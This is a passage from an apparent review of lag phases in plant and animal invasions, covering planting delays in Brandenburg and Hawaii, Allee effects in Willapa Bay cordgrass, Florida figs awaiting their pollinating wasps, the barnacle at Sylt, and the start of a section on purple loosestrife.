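Daehler thinks poor observation may have inflated many of the long estimates, since delays have often been short when someone watched a plant from the beginning. In one of the few experiments on the question, Memmott and co-workers released insect populations of different sizes, followed their growth and found only inherent lags, which is consistent with Daehler's view.

In Brandenburg, late records clearly lengthened some of the measured delays. But species introduced after the region's first flora was published had an average delay of 103 years, about seven times that of woody plants in Hawaii. If poor searching explained the difference, botanists would have had to overlook a typical escaped tree or shrub for about 90 years. They could have missed a few seedlings in a courtyard for that long, but it seems unlikely that they missed most of the species in a region with a long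 tradition of botany.

The studies also chose their species differently. Daehler included only pests, while Kowarik included every species that had begun to spread, even if it later failed. Of the 182 species that had escaped in Berlin, 16% had died out and 53% were growing wild but had not become established. If successful invaders escape sooner, as they did in New Zealand, this difference in selection would widen the gap between the studies' delays. There is little sign of such an effect in Germany, where Brändle and Brandl found no significant relationship between a species' delay and how widespread it is today. The three trees that Kowarik singles out as conservation problems, black cherry, black locust and a hybrid poplar, had delays of 29, 152 and 165 years.

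Brandenburg and Hawaii differ in climate, planting sites, choice of species and how people searched for seedlings, so the two studies alone can't show how much each factor contributes to the gap in delays. The data do show that time to maturity explains only a small part of the gap and that warming can't explain all of it. Separating the effect of climate from that of searching would require a site in a cold region where people had planted many species next to open land and looked for seedlings every year. Botanic garden records, which Daehler recommends to ecologists, might identify such a site.

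### The case for field trials

If most invaders start to spread soon after planting, a trial could identify them before gardeners and foresters plant them widely. Daehler proposes growing a new species under careful control and watching whether it seeds itself. The trial would supplement the usual pre-import risk assessment and would be most useful for valuable plants when that assessment is inconclusive.

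Such a trial would have to be long. Of the 23 Hawaiian pests, 4 had escaped within 5 years of planting, 8 within 10, 11 within 15 and 22 within 20. A ten-year trial would therefore have missed about two thirds of them, unless closer searching had found the seedlings sooner.

It is also unclear how many harmless plants a trial would reject. Daehler worked backward from known pests, so the study gives no false-positive rate. In Berlin, most escaped species never became established, and a rule that rejected every plant with a few wild seedlings would have rejected all of them. Plants could also escape from the trial itself, as the pests did from Lyon's plantings, which were a field trial of sorts.

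The evidence comes from one valley, and selecting only known pests favours short delays. A species was included only if it appeared on a 1998 list of significant invaders in Hawaii or troubled the arboretum's staff as a weed. A tree that began to seed itself in 1995, 70 years after planting, would have had little time to do either. This may partly explain why no delays fell between 23 and 89 years. Hundreds of other species grew in the valley without becoming pests, and some may still become pests.

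Figures for all of Hawaii also suggest that some plants take longer to naturalise. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental species grown there between 1840 and 1999. Of the 815 introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31% had naturalised, compared with about 2% of the rest. If nearly every species that will ever escape did so within two decades, plants introduced 40 or 60 years ago should have naturalised almost as often as the older ones. The comparison is loose, because many of the newer species may have arrived very recently and people may have planted the older ones more widely.

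A trial can also miss a plant if the test site lacks something the plant needs, such as a pollinator. In colder countries, a trial's value depends on why the Brandenburg delays were so long. If Kowarik's dates are accurate, a 20-year trial there would have detected none of the 53 species. If many of them were seeding themselves unnoticed within a few years, a gardener who checked the ground every spring could have found most of them.

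## Smooth cordgrass in Willapa Bay and slow growth at low density

Planting records can date a delay but rarely show its cause. In Willapa Bay, an estuary on the Pacific coast of Washington State, researchers tested one possible cause by experiment. Smooth cordgrass (*Spartina alterniflora*), a salt-marsh grass from the Atlantic coast of North America, grew there for most of a century before it caused concern. It then turned thousands of hectares of open mudflat into meadow. The experiments showed that isolated plants set few seeds because too little pollen reached them. This is an example of an Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly per individual when it is small or sparse.

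### From oyster beds to meadows

In the 1890s Willapa Bay's native oysters were depleted, and the federal fisheries bureau tried to restock the bay with oysters from the East Coast, which trains could deliver in about a week. The shipments continued until about 1917. Civille, Sayce and colleagues (2005) used aerial photographs, oral histories and museum records to trace the invasion in *Reconstructing a century of Spartina alterniflora invasion with historical records*. They concluded that smooth cordgrass travelled with oysters from New York harbour and colonised several parts of the bay between 1894 and 1920. Earlier accounts had described a single introduction.

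The first photograph of the grass in the bay, from 1940, shows several patches on the mud, one about 42 metres across. A seedling spreads outwards through underground stems, so a single plant can form a circular patch this large, which botanists call a clone. The ecologist Donald Strong reports the grass's later extent in a chapter of Ayres, Kerr and colleagues (2010), *Proceedings of the Third International Conference on Invasive Spartina*. Aerial photographs from 1945 show about 3 hectares of grass in widely separated places. By 2000, solid grass covered 1,670 hectares, scattered over about 6,000 of the bay's 19,000 hectares of tidal flats.

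People voiced little concern until the 1980s because the grass spread almost imperceptibly, according to the thesis *Shorebird Use of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) Meadows in Willapa Bay, Washington*. In 1995 the state legislature declared the invasion an environmental emergency. The Washington Invasive Species Council puts the infestation at about 30 hectares in 1970, 490 in 1988 and 3,400 at its peak in 2003.

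Dennis, Civille and Strong (2010) point out in *Lateral spread of invasive Spartina alterniflora in uncrowded environments* that the total area followed an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale from 1940 to 2000, although this looks like a long lag followed by an explosion. The area grew by about 12% a year and doubled every six years. Hyndman and colleagues require a real change of pace for a lag phase, so by their standard there was no lag phase in these sixty years. The Council's figures suggest some acceleration, from about 10% a year between 1945 and 1970 to 17% between 1970 and 1988, but they may come from surveys that measured the grass differently. Any larger change of pace must have come before 1940, when nobody was measuring.

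Dennis and colleagues measured 7,536 clones on photographs from 1994, 1997 and 2000, and found that the radius of a typical clone grew at a constant rate. They give the rate as 1.56 metres every three years, but this appears to be a mistake. They estimate that the square root of a clone's area grew by 2.05 metres every three years, and dividing by √π gives a radius growth of 1.16 metres, or 0.39 metres a year. At that rate, the patch in the 1940 photograph was about 54 years old rather than 40. It would therefore have started as a seedling in the 1880s, before the first colonisation that Civille and colleagues infer, though growth varied enough that a slightly faster clone could have reached that size between 1894 and 1940.

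A clone that took root in 1894 and grew at the average rate would have covered about 1,200 square metres by 1945, so 25 such clones would account for all 3 hectares. The early population may therefore have been little more than the founding plants growing outwards, with hardly any successful seedlings. But a circle that widens at a constant rate grows by a smaller percentage each year, and a 50-year-old clone adds only about 4% to its area in a year. The population needed many new seedlings to keep growing by 12% a year.

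### Pollen shortage among isolated plants

Cordgrass is wind-pollinated. Most cordgrass plants can't fertilise themselves, and a plant's female flowers open before its male ones, so it needs pollen from another plant that flowered earlier. Botanists had generally assumed that wind-pollinated plants don't run short of pollen. Heather Davis and colleagues tested this in two 2004 papers, which they summarise in the volume by Ayres and colleagues.

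In 2000, Davis and colleagues collected flower heads at five sites, half from isolated clones on bare mud and half from meadows. Only 37% of the isolated clones had set any seed, compared with 92% of the meadow plants. Among the plants that set seed, 8% of the flowers on isolated clones contained a seed, compared with 30% in meadows. These figures imply about nine times as many seeds per flower in meadows. They reported an eightfold difference in a later pollen study. Seeds from isolated clones were also less likely to germinate.

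Davis and colleagues then counted pollen grains on stigmas, the parts of the flower that catch pollen. Meadow plants had nine times as many as isolated clones, which averaged less than one grain on each half of a stigma. At one site even the meadow plants had very few, probably because it had rained for three days.

To see where the pollen went, they set up six rows of traps along the direction of the wind, from isolated clones upwind, through a meadow, to a point 100 metres beyond it across a bare channel. The air held little pollen among the isolated clones or at the meadow's windward edge. The amount rose inside the meadow, was highest at its downwind end, and fell steeply across the channel. The amounts caught in the traps correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with those on nearby stigmas. In UC Davis' *Pollination Find Could Lead to Cordgrass Control*, Davis describes pollen as fragile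 and short-lived.

This was only a correlation, and isolated plants might have set few seeds for some other reason, such as poorer mud. To test whether pollen was the cause, the researchers changed the supply. On 24 plants, they added pollen to some flower heads, kept pollen away from others and left a third group alone. On another 20 plants, they added pollen to some flower heads and left others alone. Extra pollen more than tripled the seed set of isolated clones but made no difference in meadows. Keeping pollen out cut the meadow plants' seed set more than sixfold but had no effect on the isolated clones, so the few seeds those clones set probably came from their own pollen.

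The extra pollen did not raise seed set in isolated clones to the level of meadow plants. Davis and colleagues suggest that this was because they added pollen on only three of the roughly ten days when a flower head can receive it. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. If 30% of the flowers reached the meadow level, which is eight times the usual seed set of isolated clones, and the rest were unchanged, the whole flower head would set 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 times as many seeds. However, each stigma stays receptive for about three days, so the treatment may have reached more than 30% of the flowers. In that case, something besides pollen was also limiting seed set in the isolated clones.

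The shortage ended when clones merged. Until they touched, clones with close neighbours set no more seed than remote ones. Once they merged into a continuous meadow, plants that flowered at different times stood side by side, and the air above them carried far more pollen. Merging often took decades because clones widen by less than a metre a year.

### Strong and weak Allee effects

A standard equation for a strong Allee effect is

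dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1).

N is the number of individuals and dN/dt is its rate of change. The term rN makes this rate proportional to population size. The factor (1 − N/K) represents crowding. It is close to one when the population is small and falls to zero at K, the largest number the habitat can support. The last factor, (N/A − 1), represents the Allee effect. It is negative when N is below the threshold A, zero at A and positive above it.

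A population below A therefore shrinks to nothing, and one between A and K grows until it reaches K. At exactly A it stays the same size, but any small disturbance will make it start to shrink or grow. In this equation r is the rate per individual at which a very small population declines, because the last factor is then close to −1. In simpler models r is the population's maximum growth rate.

Suppose the threshold is 100 plants, the habitat can support 1,000, and r is 0.2 a year. With 50 plants, the population changes by 0.2 × 50 × 0.95 × (−0.5), a loss of almost five plants a year. With 200, it gains 32 a year. The table shows how the population changes from different starting sizes.

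| Plants at the start | What follows |
|---|---|
| 50 | Falls to one plant in about 23 years |
| 99 | Falls to one plant in about 48 years |
| 101 | Reaches 500 plants in about 26 years |
| 110 | Reaches 500 plants in about 13 years |
| 150 | Reaches 500 plants in about 6 years |

For a weak Allee effect, the last factor has to stay positive. It could be, for example, (N + a)/(N + b), where a is positive and smaller than b. If a is half of b, a very small population grows at half the rate r, and the growth rate per individual rises toward r as numbers increase, until crowding slows it. There is no threshold below which the population shrinks.

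The Allee effect in Willapa Bay is weak because cordgrass plants live for many years and spread without seed. An isolated clone that receives no pollen still gets wider every year. If cordgrass had to grow from new seed each spring, the same pollen shortage could have wiped it out.

### How much the shortage slowed the spread

The effect on the whole invasion is harder to measure, because nobody could observe the bay without a pollen shortage. Taylor, Davis and colleagues (2004) used a simulation instead in *Consequences of an Allee Effect in the Invasion of a Pacific Estuary*. It divides a square kilometre of mudflat into a million one-square-metre cells and starts with grass in the central cell. Each year the grass grows into empty neighbouring cells and scatters seeds, a few of which take root. An isolated clone produces about 12 seeds per square metre. When two clones touch, they count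 as a meadow and produce about 500 seeds per square metre.

To remove the Allee effect, they gave isolated clones the same seed output as meadows. They ran each version 380 times over 100 simulated years, varying the other settings within the range their field data allowed. The area of grass grew by about 19% a year with the Allee effect and 31% without.

The time needed for a thousandfold increase is

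ln(1,000) / ln(1.19) = 6.91 / 0.174 ≈ 40 years

with the Allee effect, and 6.91 / 0.270 ≈ 26 years without it. The pollen shortage thus adds about 14 years. The gap widens over a longer period. To grow from one square metre to 1,670 hectares would take about 96 years at 19% and 62 years at 31%. Even without the shortage, then, the grass would have needed about six decades to cover that area from a single square metre. Most of the wait was thus an inherent lag.

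Donald Strong's chapter gives a larger effect, based on comparing the 30% annual spread in a version of the model without the Allee effect with the 12% measured on photographs of the bay. This would mean that the Allee effect slowed the spread by 60%. But the comparison attributes every difference between the simulation and the real bay to pollen. The bay has sandy areas, where about a fifth as many seedlings take root as on mud, and people had been trying to control the grass since the early 1990s. Seedling numbers also vary with the weather. In the same volume, Lambrinos and colleagues describe four years of surveys in which the average number of new seedlings ranged from 12 to 500 per hectare, with fewer after a cool, wet August.

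Comparing the model's two versions avoids this problem. The fall from 31% to 19% is a reduction of 39%, or 36% using the logarithms, 0.270 and 0.174. The grass was therefore spreading at almost two thirds of the speed it could have reached, rather than one third. Even this estimate depends on the assumption that isolated clones with enough pollen would produce as many seeds as meadows.

San Francisco Bay offers a rough comparison. Smooth cordgrass arrived there in the 1970s and crossed with the native species, and some of the hybrids can fertilise themselves. By 2002 the hybrids dominated about 1,500 hectares. Strong calculates that 30 years of growth at Willapa's 12% would have multiplied the original area by only 3.4. This is another slip, because 1.12³⁰ is about 30. Even so, one hectare would have become only 30. Strong suspects that self-fertilisation made most of the difference by removing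 the Allee effect. However, hybrids can also grow faster than either parent. In a model by Hall and co-workers in the same volume, faster growth or better seedling survival was enough to produce an accelerating invasion.

### Why a strong Allee effect rarely causes a long lag

A strong Allee effect does not easily explain decades of rarity, because the population usually dies out instead. In the numerical example above, only populations that start with 101 or 102 plants take more than 20 years to grow to 500. A population of 102 gains about one plant every three years, so a single bad winter could push it below the threshold. Long lags therefore require a starting size just above the threshold and a run of uneventful years.

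Many introductions start with far fewer individuals than they need to persist. Kanarek and Webb, in *Allee effects, adaptive evolution, and invasion success*, quote the ecologist Charles Elton's 1958 remark that far more invasions fail than succeed, and that some fail only after many years. A slowly declining population can look like one in a lag phase. The population of 99 in the table would survive for almost half a century, and botanists who found it now and then might expect it to spread eventually. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, suggest that species with strong Allee effects may be less successful invaders. If so, lists of known invaders will contain relatively few such species.

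Repeated arrivals can carry a population over the threshold. Suppose 40 plants arrive in the example habitat. After a year about 35 remain, and another 40 bring the total to 75. This falls to 72 by the following year, and a third batch of 40 raises it to 112, which is enough for the population to grow without further arrivals. If the batches arrive 20 years apart, only one or two plants from the first are left when the second arrives, and no batch succeeds. *Success rate of a biological invasion*, a mathematical study of founding populations, notes that establishment often requires several introductions. The oyster trains gave cordgrass repeated chances to reach Willapa Bay for about two decades, although it had no threshold to cross.

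Chance can have the same effect. The equation describes average births and deaths, but a good summer may produce enough extra seedlings to lift a population of 95 past the threshold of 100, and bad luck can just as easily push a population of 105 below it. The chance of survival therefore rises gradually with the number of founders instead of jumping at the threshold. If a small population crosses the threshold by luck after years of fluctuating below it, the records will show a long lag with no obvious trigger.

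A strong Allee effect can also hold back the range of a population that is already safe from extinction, because the few individuals that move beyond its edge are below the threshold. If individuals scatter at random, as in the simple model of spread, the front of the population moves at

c = √(rDK / 2A) · (1 − 2A/K),

where D again measures how widely individuals scatter. If the threshold A is less than half of K, the speed is positive and the population spreads. If it is more than half, the speed is negative and the front retreats, even though the population could persist if it already filled the whole region. A strong Allee effect is thus a better explanation for a dense population that stays in one place than for a species that remains rare everywhere.

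### Moths, finches and later tests

Gascoigne, Berec and colleagues (2009), in *Dangerously few liaisons*, treat pollination as a form of mate-finding, which makes the cordgrass comparable to animals that struggle to find a mate. Shaw and Kokko (2015) note that difficulty finding mates can slow or prevent the spread of sexually reproducing species, and cite work on the gypsy moth and the house finch.

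Female gypsy moths in North America, now often called spongy moths, cannot fly, and they attract males by scent. In a sparse colony, many never mate. Ordinary growth does not explain all of the delay before the Medford outbreak, and these missed matings could account for some of the rest. Unlike a cordgrass clone, an unmated moth dies without leaving anything behind, so small moth colonies can die out.

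House finches are native to western North America, and the eastern population descends from caged birds released on Long Island around 1940. Richard Veit and Mark Lewis (1996) reproduced that population's slow initial spread and later acceleration with a model that included an Allee effect. This is weaker evidence than the pollen experiment, because long-distance movement can also make an invasion accelerate.

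In a 2005 review, *Allee effects in biological invasions*, Caz Taylor and Alan Hastings found extensive theory but much less field evidence. In theory, Allee effects make establishment less likely, lengthen lags and slow spread. Later work has supported some of these predictions, sometimes indirectly. In *A theoretical analysis of the Allee effect in wind-pollinated cordgrass plant invasions* (2015), Murphy and Johnson simulated two invasive cordgrasses and a non-invasive species, and found weaker Allee effects in the invaders. This fits the theory, but three species are too few to show a general pattern.

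Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, ran a much larger field test with common ragweed in north-western China. They sowed between 1 and 100 seeds in each of 600 one-metre plots, spread over six habitats, and counted the plants again the following year. They estimated that a population needed between 5 and 43 plants to grow, depending on the habitat, and concluded that Allee effects mattered little once ragweed had established. But their model was

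N(t+1) = λ(1 − P)N(t) · (1 − P)N(t) / [(1 − P)N(t) + θ],

where λ is the number of offspring per plant, P is the share of plants that die before setting seed, and θ is the strength of the Allee effect. The last fraction is the chance of reproducing, and it approaches zero as the population shrinks. Any positive θ therefore produces a threshold. The experiment can estimate how large the threshold is if there is one, but fitting this model alone can't show that it exists.

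Some invaders show no sign of a pollen shortage. *Testing for ecological and genetic Allee effects in the invasive shrub* examined populations of *Senna didymobotrya* in South Africa, where the shrub needs insects to set seed. About 90% of its stigmas had received pollen, and plants in small populations produced fruit about as often as those in large ones. Fruit set was low everywhere, at 3 to 20%, so something other than population size was limiting it.

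The difference between strong and weak Allee effects also matters for eradication. Liebhold and Tobin recommend pushing a new population below its Allee threshold and letting it die out without further work. This wouldn't work for cordgrass in Willapa Bay, because a single surviving clone keeps growing. Taylor and Hastings used a simplified version of the cordgrass model to find which plants to remove first. They found it was best to start with isolated clones, which expand fastest for their size, if the yearly budget was small, and with meadows, which produce most of the seed, if it was large. The state eventually had enough money and equipment to spray whole meadows from helicopters. The Washington Invasive Species Council now puts the infestation at about one acre.

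## Florida figs and North Sea barnacles waiting for a partner or a warmer climate

Cordgrass in Willapa Bay overcame its pollen shortage as its patches widened and merged. Some introduced species can't grow out of a lag this way because they lack something that has to come from outside. Three Asian fig trees grew in Florida for more than sixty years without producing seedlings, until the wasps that pollinate them arrived. An Australasian barnacle stayed rare around the North Sea island of Sylt for about fifty years and became dominant after a run of mild winters and warm summers. The evidence about what ended the lag is much stronger for the figs than for the barnacle.

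### Fig trees without their wasps

A fig is an urn-shaped flower head with hundreds of tiny flowers on its inner wall. The Institute for Regional Conservation's *Element Stewardship Abstract for Ficus microcarpa* describes how wasps pollinate these flowers. A female wasp carrying pollen enters the fig, pollinates the flowers while laying her eggs in some of them, and dies inside. Her offspring develop in the flowers where she laid her eggs. The wingless males emerge first, mate with the females and chew a way out. The females pick up pollen as they leave for another fig.

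Nearly all of the world's 900 or so fig species need their own species of wasp to set viable seed, according to McKey and Kaufmann in *Naturalization Of Exotic Ficus Species (Moraceae) In South Florida*. People usually introduced ornamental figs as seeds or small cuttings, which carried no wasps. According to McKey in *Population biology of figs*, this gave figs a reputation as safe trees to plant.

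The table combines these accounts with planting dates from the Florida Natural Areas Inventory's *Ficus microcarpa* and the Inventory's *Ficus altissima*.

| Fig | In Florida | Wasp present | First seedlings seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurel fig (*Ficus microcarpa*) | before 1912 | early 1970s | early 1970s |
| Banyan (*F. benghalensis*) | by the late 1920s | by 1986 | 1986 |
| False banyan (*F. altissima*) | 1913 | by 1987 | 1987 |

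The last two wasp dates are inferred from the seedlings, since nobody saw the wasps arrive. Four other wasp species that live in laurel figs without pollinating them also appeared in Florida. McKey takes this as a sign that all the wasps came together, as larvae inside imported figs.

Until the wasps arrived, the figs could increase only when people planted more. Their lag was therefore prolonged rather than inherent, and it could have lasted as long as the wasps were absent.

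The same sequence followed in Hawaii and Bermuda. In Hawaii, foresters released the laurel fig's wasp on purpose, to obtain seed for replanting damaged forests. McKey, using the notices of the local entomological society, dates the release to 1938. McKey and Kaufmann give 1920–21, but that date probably belongs to the wasps of two Australian figs, which foresters released in 1921 and 1922. Birds then scattered the laurel fig's seeds widely, and the seedlings became weeds. In Bermuda, people planted laurel figs mainly in the late 1940s and 1950s, and the wasp and the first seedlings appeared around 1980. The lag was about 30 years in Bermuda and at least 60 in Florida. The lags differed because of when people planted the trees and when the wasp arrived, so neither length is a trait of the species.

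The wasps also needed enough trees. An adult female lives from a few hours to two weeks, and the figs on one tree usually ripen together, so she must find another tree with figs at the right stage. McKey describes a simulation of an African fig in which a wasp population typically needed 95 trees to last four years, and in one run needed 294. Wasps that reached Miami in 1915 might well have died out. By the late 1980s, each of the three fig species averaged about one tree or more per kilometre of street in the suburbs McKey and Kaufmann surveyed. Laurel figs may support wasps with fewer trees, because a single tree can bear figs at different stages.

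The number of wasps mattered less, because a female lays all her eggs in one fig and her offspring mate there. A few founders therefore don't have the trouble finding mates that holds back sparse gypsy moth colonies.

Even after the wasps arrived, the figs differed in how well they spread. In early 1988 McKey and Kaufmann mapped the young fig trees on about 15 hectares of the University of Miami campus. Laurel figs had far more young per adult tree than false banyans, and their young grew an average of 109 metres from the nearest adult, compared with 30 metres for false banyans. Laurel fig fruits are about a centimetre across, small enough for many birds to eat, and McKey and Kaufmann saw eleven bird species feeding on them in four hours. False banyan fruits are twice as wide, too large for the local birds to swallow whole.

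But they found no young trees on several walks through two patches of hardwood forest in Everglades National Park, and suggested that the invasion might be in a lag phase. The seedlings of the early 1970s were probably still too young to fruit, since laurel figs in Hong Kong start at about 20 years old. By 1996 the Institute for Regional Conservation could list twelve Florida counties where the tree had escaped, and UF/IFAS's *Ficus microcarpa* now classes it as a Category 1 invasive plant. The wasp's arrival made seedlings possible, but a further delay followed while they grew up and birds carried their seeds into wild land.

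### Root fungi and borrowed microbes

Pines also depend on partners: fungi that live on their roots and help them take up nutrients. On Isla Victoria, a lake island in Argentine Patagonia, foresters planted many kinds of conifer in the early twentieth century, but few spread far from the plantations. Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2009), in *Lack of belowground mutualisms hinders Pinaceae invasions*, grew conifer seedlings in a greenhouse with soil from near the plantations or farther away. Seedlings with the distant soil had fewer fungi on their roots and grew less.

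This evidence is experimental, whereas the Florida record rests on the timing of events. The greenhouse results show that a shortage of fungi can hold seedlings back, but not how much of the delay across the island that shortage explains. The figs' wasps can fly from tree to tree across a city, but fungi have to reach each new patch of soil, so the lag could end near the plantations long before it ended on the far side of the island.

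A more speculative idea is that introduced animals lack useful microbes and acquire them from native species. Martignoni and Kolodny (2024), in *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk*, suggest this could happen when related animals share a shelter or eat each other's droppings. The microbes might help the introduced animals digest local food or resist local diseases.

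Their mathematical model divides the introduced population into animals with and without native microbes, and both groups compete with a native species. Transfers between species happen at random, at an average rate of

λNI,

where N is the number of native animals, I is the number of introduced animals without the microbes, and λ measures how easily the microbes pass between the two species. If there are 1,000 native and 20 introduced animals, and λ is one in a million per year, the rate is 0.02 transfers a year. The average wait for the first transfer is then 50 years. After that, the introduced animals can pass the microbes to each other and to their young. In one scenario, the newcomer stays scarce beside the native species until a transfer happens, then multiplies and partly or wholly displaces it.

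The proposal rests on this model, not on data from an invasion. Martignoni and Kolodny do cite evidence that microbes can change an animal quickly, such as bean bugs that become resistant to a pesticide as soon as they acquire bacteria that break it down. But they built the model on the assumption that a transfer of microbes brings a large benefit, so it will produce a lag if the transfer comes late. Testing the idea would require comparing an invader's microbes from before and after its numbers rose sharply, and showing that the new microbes caused the rise.

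### The barnacle at Sylt

*Austrominius modestus* is a small barnacle from southern Australia and New Zealand that reached Britain before 1943, probably on naval ships or flying boats. Witte, Buschbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Does climatic warming explain why an introduced barnacle finally takes over*, followed its history at Sylt, off the German coast. The first record there, from 1955, was of five individuals, and the barnacle stayed scarce for decades. It became fairly common between 1993 and 1995, then almost disappeared after the severe winter of 1995–96. Its density on mussel and oyster beds rose from about 70 per square metre in 1997 to about 70,000 in 2007, equivalent to doubling every year.

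In 2007, Witte and colleagues counted barnacles along four lines from the high-tide mark to the low-tide mark. The table gives the average number per square metre.

| Barnacle | May 2007 | September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| *Austrominius modestus* (introduced) | 3,756 | 12,474 |
| *Semibalanus balanoides* (native) | 3,859 | 2,728 |
| *Balanus crenatus* (native) | 3,625 | 1,589 |

The change from earlier years looks larger in the September figures than it was, because the introduced barnacle settles from June to October and the native ones mainly in April and May. In May the three species were about equally common. But when the researchers returned to some of the sites early in 2009, they found almost no *Semibalanus* left on the mussels and oysters.

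Witte and colleagues attribute the *Austrominius* outbreak to temperature. The barnacle does best above 20°C, produces several broods in a warm season and can mature in about eight weeks, so a warm summer allows more breeding. Many die in cold winters. The local weather station has recorded air temperature since 1955, and the April to August average rose by about 0.03°C a year, or 1.6°C over the whole period. They report no such trend for winter, but the January to March average stayed above 0.5°C in every year after the severe winter of 1995–96. Six of the ten warmest summers and five of the ten warmest winters fell between 1999 and 2008.

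The crash of 1996 supports the argument about winters because it came when the cold returned. The effect of the warm summers is less clear. They occurred in the same years as the mild winters, and the gradual rise in summer temperatures since 1955 doesn't by itself explain why the barnacle increased so sharply after 1996. Counts from earlier mild spells would help to separate the two effects, but Witte and colleagues found only one survey from before 1996 that gave densities. Apart from that survey, their series begins just after the crash, when even a population returning to its usual level would have grown fast. But the increase went far beyond a recovery, since the barnacle had never been dominant before.

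### Other changes on the same shore

Oyster farmers had been bringing Pacific oysters to the area since the mid-1980s, and by 2005 the oysters were turning most of the mussel beds into reefs. Barnacles grow on shells, so the reefs might have helped *Austrominius*.

Witte and colleagues tested whether the barnacle settled more readily among oysters. They put cleaned mussels and oysters in cages on the shore and found no significant difference in the number of young barnacles per square centimetre. They also placed plastic panels inside rings of oysters, mussels, both or neither, and again found no significant difference. These experiments count against a preference for oysters, but they can't show whether the reefs increased the total surface for barnacles. The researchers instead point to empty space they saw on shells and wooden sea defences, which suggests that barnacles had not been short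 of room to settle.

They also used other measurements from the area to rule out falling salinity and a growing food supply. Their experiments did not test whether the barnacle itself had changed, or whether more larvae were drifting in from growing populations farther south. If warming had increased those populations, the extra larvae could have contributed to the outbreak at Sylt.

Other introduced species around the island also did well in the warmer years. The slipper limpet, present since the 1930s, became more abundant than ever once severe winters grew rare, and a cordgrass planted in the 1920s began to spread again. Witte and colleagues link the Pacific oyster's success to warm summers. Species this different probably had few other triggers in common, but researchers looking for effects of warming would naturally choose species that had increased.

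At Lough Hyne, a sea lough in southern Ireland, *Austrominius* was absent in the 1950s, scarce in the 1980s and dominant by 2001. Yet the cold winters of 2010 and 2011 had no clear effect on it there. The explanation for Sylt, where winters are colder, may still hold, but the barnacle's rise in other places may need a different one.

Warming over time remains the most plausible trigger at Sylt. Robeck and colleagues could not test for this kind of trigger in their plant records.

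### Thresholds and single events

Unlike the arrival of a wasp, warming is gradual, but it can have a sudden effect once it passes a threshold. Suppose the number of barnacles doubles in every year with a mild winter, and a severe winter kills 99% of them. The population then needs between six and seven mild years to recover from one severe winter, since 2⁶·⁶⁴ ≈ 100. If every fifth winter is severe, the population falls to 16% of its size over each five-year cycle, and only larvae from elsewhere can sustain it. If every tenth winter is severe, it grows about fivefold over each ten-year cycle. A modest drop in the frequency of severe winters can thus allow a species that had always been rare to take over.

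People can measure a gradual change before the outbreak, though they may not know where the threshold is, but a single event may give no warning. In the microbe example above, the chance of a transfer is about 2% every year, whether the population has been there for 50 years or a week. The odds of such an event can change, however. McKey points out that the growth of fast commercial flights made short-lived insects such as fig wasps more likely to arrive alive.

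Many lags involve both a gradual change and a single event. In Florida, the number of fig trees probably had to pass a threshold before the arrival of a few wasps could matter. The event can also be a spell of weather, as when one cold summer set off the outbreak of spiny water fleas in Lake Mendota.

Some triggers are harder to reverse than others. Another severe winter could cut back the barnacles at Sylt, at least for a few years. McKey and Kaufmann expect Florida's fig wasps to survive cold snaps in scattered pockets and recover. In Bermuda, officials tried to eliminate the wasps in winter, when few trees bear figs. By one estimate, removing the figs from only 18 to 30 of the island's 500 trees might have starved them out. The attempt failed, probably because nobody could find every fruiting tree.

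### Knowing what was missing

The population of a species in an inherent lag is already growing, so a few good counts can be enough to project its growth. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* that sleeper populations are less predictable because they need an outside trigger. A count of wild fig seedlings in Florida in 1960 would have found none, and a projection from that count would have predicted none in later years.

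The counts also could not have been used to predict which species would spread. More than 60 introduced fig species grew in southern Florida, and the three that became weedy were not the most common. The most common in McKey and Kaufmann's street survey was *Ficus benjamina*, which still had no established pollinating wasp. Someone would have needed to know how figs reproduce to predict which event would set off an invasion, and even then could not have predicted when it would happen.

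Growers knew their figs were sterile because the pollinating wasp was missing, but they wrongly treated its absence as a permanent safeguard. McKey, by contrast, confidently expected in 1989 that more wasps would reach their trees overseas. In *Escapees and Accomplices*, Nadel, Frank and Knight judged that conditions in Florida might also suit pollination of two more species. The laurel fig's wasp had reached California by 1994, and the tree has since naturalised there.

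Observers can also know about one missing condition and overlook another. The wasp that pollinates the sacred fig (*Ficus religiosa*) has been in Israel for decades, but McKey reports that the tree is unlikely ever to sustain itself there. Its seeds ripen mainly in the hot, dry summer and need constant moisture to germinate, so seedlings survive only near sprinklers or in other unusually damp spots.

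Biologists had known since the 1960s that cold winters killed the barnacle in large numbers. They could have predicted that milder winters would help it, but to foresee the takeover they would also have needed to know how mild the winters had to be, and for how long.

A risk assessment can allow for a missing partner by stating how a species' rating would change if the partner arrived. Plant Pono, a Hawaiian guide to the risks of garden plants, does this for the false banyan. The tree has not naturalised in Hawaii, but Plant Pono says it would rate as high risk if its wasp became established.

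## Purple loosestrife in North America and adaptation after arrival

The fig trees in Florida and the barnacles at Sylt stayed rare until something around them changed. A lag phase can also end because the species itself adapts after its introduction. Purple loosestrife (*Lythrum salicaria*), a tall Eurasian herb of marshes and riverbanks, is one of the best-studied examples of this kind of adaptation in an invasive plant. It attracted little attention in North America for a century or more, then took over wetlands across the north-east. Experiments show that it has adapted to short northern summers and produces far more seed there as a result. But it became a pest before it spread into northern Ontario, so adaptation to the far north can't have ended the lag, though earlier adaptation nearer the coast might have.

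### From ballast heaps to inland marshes

Thompson, Stuckey and Thompson (1987), in *Spread, Impact, and Control of Purple Loosestrife*, describe several ways the plant could have crossed the Atlantic. Ships sailing west with little cargo often took on wet sand from European tidal flats as ballast and dumped it on arrival, and loosestrife grew in most of the estuaries they left. Seeds also travelled in raw wool, and settlers and nurseries brought the plant as a herb and an ornamental. By the 1830s loosestrife was so well established that the botanists Torrey and Gray thought it "probably native". Most sources place its arrival in the early 1800s, but Colautti and Barrett (2013), in *Rapid Adaptation to Climate Facilitates Range Expansion of an Invasive Plant*, put it in the mid-eighteenth century.

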